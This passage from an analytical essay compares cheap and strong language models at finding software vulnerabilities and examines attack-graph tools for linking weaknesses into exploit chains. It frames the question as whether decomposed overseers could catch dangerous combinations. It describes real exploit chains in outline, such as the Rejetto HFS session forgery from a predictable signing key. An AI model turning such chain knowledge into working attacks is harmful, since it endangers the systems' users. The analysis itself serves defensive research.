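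The reviewer could also consider only what the scanner reported, so it would miss any fault between two files that neither file's findings mentioned. Nobody checked the hundreds of lower-ranked findings, so the scan's false-alarm rate is unknown.

Fort acknowledges that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had earlier found with its full commercial system. He expects it to miss many of the more complex logical bugs. On the OpenSSL flaw he chose as a representative example, the full-sized GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs and gpt-5.4-nano in one. He credits the small model with spotting a suspicious pattern across four levels of function calls, in which the code discarded a safety setting, but he doesn't say whether it was a real fault.

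### What the false alarms look like up close

*System Over Model, Tested* describes how an outside researcher repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. The researcher, who sells a course on such methods, used AISLE's scanner with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. Gemma's run ended with 30 findings and GPT-OSS's with 21, but neither list included the known flaw.

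Both misses were largely due to chance. Gemma had hallucinated a length check, but it found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the same file. GPT-OSS had found the flaw and then rejected it during triage, but it kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeats. Repeated runs work well against errors like these, much as voting removed random mistakes from the Towers of Hanoi run.

The false alarms were a bigger problem. The researcher checked all 30 of Gemma's findings against the source code, and only one was a real defect, an unrelated bug that can make the program lock itself up. Anyone relying on that list would have had to rule out 29 plausible reports.

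The researcher then added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back through the function's callers to check whether an attacker could reach the code and control the values involved. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS's 21 to 4. When the researcher fed in the known flaw, the stage kept it all five times. In the post, the researcher doesn't say whether the one real defect among Gemma's 30 findings was one of the 5 kept.

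In this experiment, a weak model combined facts from several functions, and doing so helped a great deal. But it did this only for faults it had already identified as possible, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would detect a harmless-looking value that causes problems elsewhere.

### Flaws that depend on distant code

The dispute had so far centred on two flaws that each fit inside one function. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, four of which depend on what happens elsewhere in the code. They gave each model the file or files containing the flaw, tools for reading and searching source code, and three attempts per flaw. A second model call checked each candidate, and the researchers judged by hand whether it matched the real flaw.

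| Flaw | What a reader has to connect | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | A copy and the missing check beside it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Several conditions in one function | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux locks | Settings accepted in one place and interpreted in another | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | A counter and a marker that can take the same value | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
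| FFmpeg, MPEG-TS files | A count carried across helper functions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | An early exit and later clean-up code | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models found the FreeBSD flaw in 4 of 9 attempts and the last four flaws in 2 of 36. GPT-5.5 also came across the MPEG-TS flaw once while working on the JPEG-XS flaw, which is in the same file.

The H.264 flaw is almost purely an interaction fault. A table uses the number 65,535 to mean "empty", and a counter of slices (sections of a picture) can reach 65,535 in an unusual video. Counting slices and using a large number as a marker are each harmless alone, but together they cause a failure when later code treats a real slice as an empty entry.

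The three models proposed 53 candidates between them. Most were plausible problems in the right file, and the models settled on these instead of working out the condition that the real patch restored. In 36 attempts at flaws that depend on distant code, the models could search the source but usually failed to connect that code to the flaw.

Model strength seems to have helped, since GPT-5.5 was the only model to find any of the last four flaws. But the sample is tiny, and one of the model names looks wrong. The paper calls its second model Claude Opus 4.7, but its methods section gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

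GPT-5.5's 18 attempts also cost far more than Kimi K2's, about $61 against $3.50, so equal spending would have paid for more than 300 Kimi attempts. Some of those might have succeeded, since Kimi's failure in all 18 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. But if Kimi had kept producing candidates at the same rate, someone would have had about 365 to check.

A blogger's test similarly found that bugs involving several files were the hardest. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", used nine bugs that Anthropic credits to Mythos and that were most likely too recent for the models to have seen in training. The author told each model which file to examine and gave it access to the whole repository. The best models to finish the set, including GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper MiMo, found four of the nine.

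The author ran each model once on each bug and says the results prove nothing. A score of four out of nine is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%. A version of Google's open Gemma 4 also found four, but it had extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. One of the four was a hard bug that only Claude Opus had found before.

Neither *Will It Mythos?* nor David and Gervais's experiment tested Mythos. Both used bugs that Mythos had already found, so it has a perfect score by construction, and any bugs that smaller models might find but Mythos would miss were excluded. Anthropic's search also covered many files and cost far more. The tests can show that another model misses some of these bugs, but not how much worse it is than Mythos in general.

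### Better models or more searching

A fairer comparison would hold spending constant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that nobody had published such a comparison for finding flaws (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). It concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found weaker evidence that it was much better at finding flaws.

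Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations jumped after Mythos arrived, exceeding the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

The software library curl offers a small check on this. Curl's lead developer reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a scan with Mythos found one minor vulnerability, and he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced kinds of issues than earlier AI tools had. However, programmers had already examined curl with several of those tools, and even a very good model will find little in well-searched code unless the earlier tools all missed the same kinds of faults. If curl contained many interaction faults that only a strong model could detect, Mythos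 should have found more of them, but nobody knows whether curl contained many such faults.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in discovery may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Anthropic gave little information about false alarms when it announced the model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings but not how often Mythos flagged sound code. Epoch AI's evidence comes from users, including the curl developers and the internet company Cloudflare.

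Part of the explanation is that Mythos can often build a working exploit, which confirms that a suspected flaw is real. A weak model that can run the program could get some of the same benefit. But when a fault depends on how three functions interact, working out which input to try may take nearly as much understanding as finding the fault.

AISLE went further in June, when Fort argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's commercial system matches Mythos at discovering flaws, though not at exploiting them or combining several into an attack. His evidence is a count of CVEs, which are public records of individual vulnerabilities. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic had three each. In the April release of OpenSSL, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, which AISLE had reported first.

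AISLE found its three FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished there, so Anthropic's search was not exhaustive, even with a very strong model. But these counts don't give detection rates, because nobody knows how many flaws remain, how much each company spent or which code each examined. AISLE's commercial system is also far more elaborate than the simple scanner. Fort says AISLE has used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record is not evidence about small models alone. He also doesn't separate flaws that cross functions from those that don't.

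### Larger tests from July onwards

In *HoF-Bench*, AISLE researchers Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on a larger set of flaws, 95 CVEs that the company's own system had found in eight projects. They ran each model four times through a version of the three-stage scanner. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 over its four runs. A stronger model judged whether each finding matched the real flaw, but took no part in the search.

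This is the best evidence so far that cheap models can find a wide range of real flaws. It is less informative about splitting the work, because the researchers used the known answers to choose one to seven files for each flaw and gave the model those files together. For the 31 of the 95 flaws that involve more than one file, this choice may have put the related pieces side by side, which a scheme with isolated workers can't count on. The paper gives no separate score for those 31.

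The programming language mattered more than the type of flaw. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that in the web applications a reader can usually see within the chosen files where untrusted data comes in, whereas the C flaws depend on state that builds up over many function calls. If they are right, the low score in C partly reflects how badly these models do when the evidence is outside the chosen files.

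Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four runs than in one. Mixing models helped a little more. Twelve runs shared among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. All the models together, over forty runs with briefings, still missed 11 flaws, 9 of them in C.

The model could request searches of the wider code while writing a briefing, so the briefings could include facts from outside the chosen files. They reduced the number of flaws that every model missed from 16 to 11. Over all models and flaws, though, the share found rose only from 51.9% to 54.1%, which could be due to chance, while the number of findings to review rose by a quarter. CPRVul's profiles of neighbouring functions gave a similarly small gain to a model trained to reason about them.

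The test included no code without flaws, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. But they counted three to four distinct findings for every known flaw that a model found. Some of those findings may be real flaws that nobody has confirmed. The researchers also didn't run a strong model as a detector, so the 65 can't be compared with a strong model's result.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) tested models on flaws that let a user reach another person's data by changing an identifier, because the program never checks who owns the data. The check could be in any of several functions, so a reader often has to look beyond the one that fetches the data. In this respect, these flaws are closer to interaction faults than the FreeBSD overflow is. The table shows a few of the 17 set-ups.

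| Model | Share of 144 real flaws found | Share of reports that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

GPT-5.6 luna, which Simecek and colleagues class as a small model, nearly matched Claude Opus 5 at less than a sixth of the cost. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by share of flaws found. At face value, Mythos, a strong model, did worse than several cheap ones at finding flaws that may depend on more than one function.

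The Mythos result is hard to interpret, however. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it used a different method to match the findings to the known flaws. The software around a model made a large difference in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three set-ups as in the worst. Semgrep's own product reached 72.2%, and the company states its interest in that result. All the models in the table searched whole codebases, so their scores compare strong and weak models on that task but don't show how weak models would do on parts of it.

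By the autumn, the models called "small" or "weak" had become more capable. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos Preview reached its first users, developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Yet in Semgrep's test, GLM 5.3 found only 11.7% of the access flaws, fewer than its predecessor GLM 5.2. An overseer could soon have a checker about as good at developing exploits as the previous spring's strong model, but would still need to test separately whether that checker notices a missing check in another function.

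## Weaknesses that matter only in combination

An unchecked count or a missing ownership check is a fault in its own right, even if a reviewer has to read several functions to see it. An exploit chain combines several weaknesses to reach an outcome that none of them permits alone. Competent reviewers may have found every weakness in the chain and reasonably rated each one minor.

*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, by Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, describes such chains as the typical way into a network, with each exploit creating the conditions for the next. Defenders have long looked for these chains using an arrangement much like the one the optimists propose. A scanner examines each machine separately, and a program combines the results.

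### What a weakness needs and what it creates

Each weakness in a chain depends on some conditions and creates others. Suppose a company wants to protect its payroll records, and three reviewers each examine one part of its computer systems and report one minor finding.

| Finding | Needs | Creates | Why it looks minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody closed an old guest account on the booking system | Internet access | A login to the booking system | The system holds only room bookings |
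| The booking system's logs contain a password for the reporting server | A login to the booking system | The password | Only staff should have logins |
| The reporting server can read payroll records, which it doesn't need to do | The password | The payroll records | Only the finance team should have the password |

A simple program can find the chain without any understanding of the three systems:

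1. It lists the conditions that any outsider already meets, which here is only internet access.
2. It looks for findings whose needs are all on the list, and adds the conditions they create.
3. It repeats the second step until it has nothing new to add.
4. If the payroll records are on the list, it reports a chain.

The first pass adds the login, the second adds the password and the third adds the payroll records. The company can break the chain by fixing any one of the three findings.

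The reasons in the last column are assumptions about the surroundings, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. The second reviewer assumed that only staff could log in, but the guest account makes that false. The program catches the problem by comparing what each finding needs with what the other findings provide.

### Attack graphs

Ammann and colleagues call a single chain an attack path, and the set of all possible paths an attack graph. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, by Phillips and Swiler, describes an early system that could find the paths most likely to succeed or those that took an attacker the least effort. In practice, though, specialist teams drew attack graphs by hand, which is slow, error-prone, and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

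Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, present a method by Oleg Sheyner, Jeannette Wing and others that builds the graph with a model checker. The user supplies a description of the network, which covers:

- the machines, the services they run and their known weaknesses
- which machines can connect to each other through the firewall, and which accept logins from each other without a password
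- what the intruder can do at the start
- a list of possible attacks, with what each one needs and what it changes
- a security property, such as "no intruder gains full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm".

An ordinary model checker returns one sequence of events that breaks the property. The researchers changed theirs to return every state from which the intruder can still succeed. It works backwards from the intruder's goal, so it explores only weaknesses that lead to that goal. In the payroll example, it would start from the records and trace back through the password and the login. It would never reach a flaw in an office printer that gave access to nothing else.

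The graph provably contains every successful attack that is possible in the model. The proof doesn't cover weaknesses or connections that the user left out of the model.

Their example had two machines behind a firewall. An alarm system watched the machines' traffic with the internet, but not with each other. The graph showed that an intruder who took over the first machine unnoticed could go on to the second, the database machine, without setting off the alarm. The unwatched link does no harm while both machines are secure, so someone reviewing either machine alone would have little reason to mention it.

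The researchers also used the graph to compare defences, with detection rates they chose arbitrarily. An intruder using the best strategy would succeed undetected 20% of the time. Watching the link between the machines would reduce this to 2.5%, while adding a monitor on the database machine would reduce it only to 16%.

Building the graph took about five seconds for this small network, which had 101 reachable states. The researchers then added two machines, four kinds of attack, and more weaknesses and firewall settings, which raised the number of reachable states to 6,190 and the running time to two hours. Model checking took only five minutes of that. The rest was spent producing the graph with an inefficient procedure that the team was working to improve.

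Deciding what to fix can also take a lot of computation. If many chains overlap, finding the smallest set of attacks to block is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Finding some set that blocks every chain is much easier, but it may be larger than necessary.

### MulVAL

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the combining step much more efficient. A scanner on each machine reports that machine's known flaws and settings. A central program combines these reports with the firewall rules, a list of users and a policy on who may access what. It then applies general rules to derive new facts. Under one rule, an attacker who can reach a service with a certain kind of flaw gains that service's privileges.

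The researchers needed only 393 lines of rules because the rules describe types of attack, not individual flaws. New flaws come in as data from public databases, so nobody has to write a rule for each one.

MulVAL is fast because it assumes that gaining one privilege never makes an attacker lose another (monotonicity). Once the program has established that an attacker can do something, it never has to recheck it, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. Thirty conditions that can each be true or false have more than a billion possible combinations, but a program that only adds facts can add at most 30.

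The table shows how long the central program took on an ordinary PC of the time.

| Machines in the network | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 |
| 2,000 | 15.8 |

Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 machines made the run about four times as long, which is far from exponential growth. Scanning one machine took about four minutes, but all the machines can run their scanners at the same time.

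*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on monotonicity can't represent some real situations. For example, an attack might crash a service that the next step needs. MulVAL would ignore the crash and report the chain anyway, so in cases like this the monotonicity assumption leads to false alarms but not missed chains.

Combining reports can also reduce the number of urgent findings. Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users, where the scanner found four known flaws on the workstations. Only one gave an outsider a path to the users' files, and the administrators patched it. Only someone who already had access to the machine could use the other three. The administrators trusted their users, so they could leave these flaws unpatched and avoid a restart. That would have been a mistake if the network had a forgotten guest account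 like the one in the payroll example.

### Facts that nobody thinks to record

Ou and colleagues also describe a simulated attack in three stages. The attacker first uses a flaw to take control of a web server. That server is allowed to contact a file server, which the attacker then takes over through a second flaw. The third stage needs no flaw, because the workstations run programs kept on the file server. The attacker can tamper with those programs and wait for someone to run one.

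Someone inspecting a workstation for faults would probably not report where it keeps its programs. The administrators had chosen this arrangement to avoid installing every program on every machine. MulVAL can find the chain because its scanner records file sharing whether or not it looks suspicious. The researchers had included rules about file sharing after system administrators told them it had contributed to many intrusions. As with the summaries in Infer, someone knew in advance which harmless-looking facts to collect.

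The dispute over weak models is therefore about whether the local reports are complete. If they contain every relevant condition, a short program can combine them in seconds, even for thousands of machines, and the scheme may not need a strong model at all. But the aggregator can't detect a dangerous combination if one of its conditions looked harmless and nobody recorded it.

In the payroll example, suppose the second reviewer decides that a password in logs that only staff can read isn't worth mentioning. The program adds the login to its list, finds nothing that requires it, and reports that no outsider can reach the payroll records. That conclusion follows from the reports, but it is false. Even a very capable aggregator couldn't deduce from the other two reports that the logs contain a password. It could at most request another review of the booking system.

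Workers will miss a chain if they fail to record even one of its conditions, so longer chains are harder to find. The least conspicuous condition has the most effect on whether they capture the whole chain. If they independently record each of two conditions 90% of the time but a third only 10% of the time, they will capture all three about 8% of the time.

Workers could record more conditions. This adds less work than it sounds, because recording a condition doesn't raise an alarm, and nobody has to look at it unless it turns out to be part of a chain. In the test with 2,000 machines, MulVAL's central program took in about 12,000 lines of scanner output. An ordinary program can read that much, so free labour, which Wei Dai suggested as a cure for poor coordination, looks more practical here.

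However, the program can use only facts that fit its rules. MulVAL had no rules for flaws that leak information, because the database it relied on didn't record exactly what each flaw leaked. Partly for this reason, it could handle only 169 of 202 known flaws in Red Hat Linux, or 84%. The password in the booking system's logs is a leak, so MulVAL would have missed the payroll chain even if a worker had reported the leak.

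It takes little skill for one language model to describe such a leak in ordinary words and for another to recognise that "a password for the reporting server" in one report is what a second report calls "reporting credentials". Finding other links between reports requires knowing a technical fact that neither contains, so the strength of the aggregator may matter a good deal for those.

MulVAL can partly make up for missing reports by checking whether an attacker could break the security policy if a program had a flaw that nobody has found yet. On a network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing a hypothetical flaw in each program in turn took 12 seconds. Testing flaws in all 190 pairs of programs took 273 seconds. There are 1,140 combinations for three flaws and 15,504 for five.

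These runs show administrators where an overlooked flaw would do the most damage, which could help them decide where to look harder. But the imagined flaws are all of kinds that the rules already cover. A MulVAL run could include an imagined flaw in the booking system's software that lets an intruder take it over, but not a password in the logs.

### Chains found with Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its examples included attacks that combined several flaws. In one, as Fort recounts, the model linked four browser vulnerabilities to escape the sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. In others, it combined Linux kernel flaws to gain privileges that an ordinary user shouldn't have. Fort, whose company competes with Anthropic in finding vulnerabilities, calls this work sophisticated.

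These chains show that a strong model can combine flaws, but they are weaker evidence that only a strong model could have protected the software. A flaw that breaks one layer of a browser's defences is usually worth reporting even if the other layers hold. Separate workers might have found some or all of the four flaws without seeing how they fit together, and fixing one of them could have broken the chain. The case for a strong model would be better if some of the flaws had looked harmless on their own.

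Outsiders could hardly check this at the time of the announcement. Anthropic withheld the details of most of its findings because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. This was reasonable, but it meant the published examples were few and possibly unrepresentative.

A later case, involving the web file-sharing program Rejetto HFS, is easier to examine. On 30 September 2026, Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3.ai published an account of a serious vulnerability in it that he said was found using Mythos. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026), the developers had released a patch in July, and attempts to exploit the flaw began the day after Hanley's account appeared.

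The vulnerability combines two weaknesses. After someone logs in, the server recognises them by a token signed with a secret key. The program made this key with a random-number generator that isn't designed for secrets. It also sent other numbers from the same generator to anyone who started to log in. An outsider could work out the key from those numbers and pose as an administrator. Administrators are allowed to add code for the server to run, so the outsider could take over the server.

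Set out like the payroll findings, the chain looks like this:

| Fact about the program | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|
| The login process sends out numbers from the generator | Internet access | A sample of the generator's output |
| The signing key comes from the same generator | A sample of the output | The key, and so an administrator's access |
| Administrators can add code | An administrator's access | Control of the server |

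Two workers could have contributed the first two facts, but the second would have taken more insight. Making a secret key with an unsuitable generator is a recognised type of weakness, and VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* cites its entry in a public catalogue. A worker who saw only the code that makes the key might well have reported it. Sending a random number during login is less suspicious, because many login methods do so by design.

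The third fact is a documented feature, so a worker looking for faults would have no reason to report it. Without it, an aggregator would still have found a path to administrator access, which is serious enough. To link the first two facts, the aggregator would have to know that some of this generator's output can reveal the rest. Specialists know this well, and someone could write it as a rule, but MulVAL's 2005 rules didn't cover such leaks.

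The developers could have fixed the problem after finding only its first half, the weak generator that made the key. If they had replaced that generator, the numbers sent during login would no longer have revealed the key. Seeing the whole chain mainly helped in judging how urgent the repair was. A weak generator on its own might have been left in a long list of minor findings, but the combined vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

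It's unclear how much of the linking Mythos did in this case. VulnCheck's advisory credits Hanley "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". According to a 4 December notice on Horizon3's web page *Proactive Security Virtual Summit*, the company's researchers used Mythos to discover and prove the vulnerability. Hanley is an experienced researcher, and neither description separates his contribution from the model's. No one reported giving the same program to a weaker model, so the case can't show that a strong one was necessary.

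### One flaw as a building block

Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself, but he makes an exception for part of this work. His example is the FreeBSD flaw that all eight of his small models detected. To turn it into a full attack, Mythos had to deliver more than three times as much data as the flaw lets through at once. It did this by using the flaw repeatedly to deliver the data in pieces.

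Fort told the small models about the limit and asked how they would overcome it. None proposed using the flaw repeatedly. Several suggested other approaches that he considered plausible starting points, though he didn't test them. He concludes that treating a flaw as a "reusable building block" is what distinguishes models of Mythos's class.

This chain uses the same weakness several times. Each use leaves in place the condition the weakness needs and makes a small change that the next use can build on. An attack graph can represent this only if someone has recorded that the weakness is repeatable and that its effects last. A worker who wrote only "permits a small overflow" would have described the weakness correctly but omitted both facts, which are what made it so dangerous.

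Fort adds that he tested the models without tools, and expects the gap to narrow if they can run programs and try things out. It may have narrowed already, since GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits. But an overseer's models have a different job from an attacker's. An attacker needs only one working chain, and can keep the whole plan in mind while looking for missing pieces. An overseer whose workers see only parts has to collect the pieces before anyone knows what plan they would form.

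Fort's main argument for small models is coverage. He compares them to a thousand adequate detectives who can search everywhere, while a single brilliant detective has to guess where to look. This is a good argument for flaws that matter on their own, and broad coverage would also help to fill in an attack graph. But to fill it in, the models would have to record details that don't look like flaws, and Fort's scanner prompts them to report bugs.

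None of the comparisons by AISLE, Semgrep, or David and Gervais tested whether small models, alone or in a team, could link separate weaknesses into a chain. Scores for finding single flaws are a poor substitute for such a test, because a team could find nearly every flaw that is dangerous by itself and still fail to record that the workstations run their programs from the file server.
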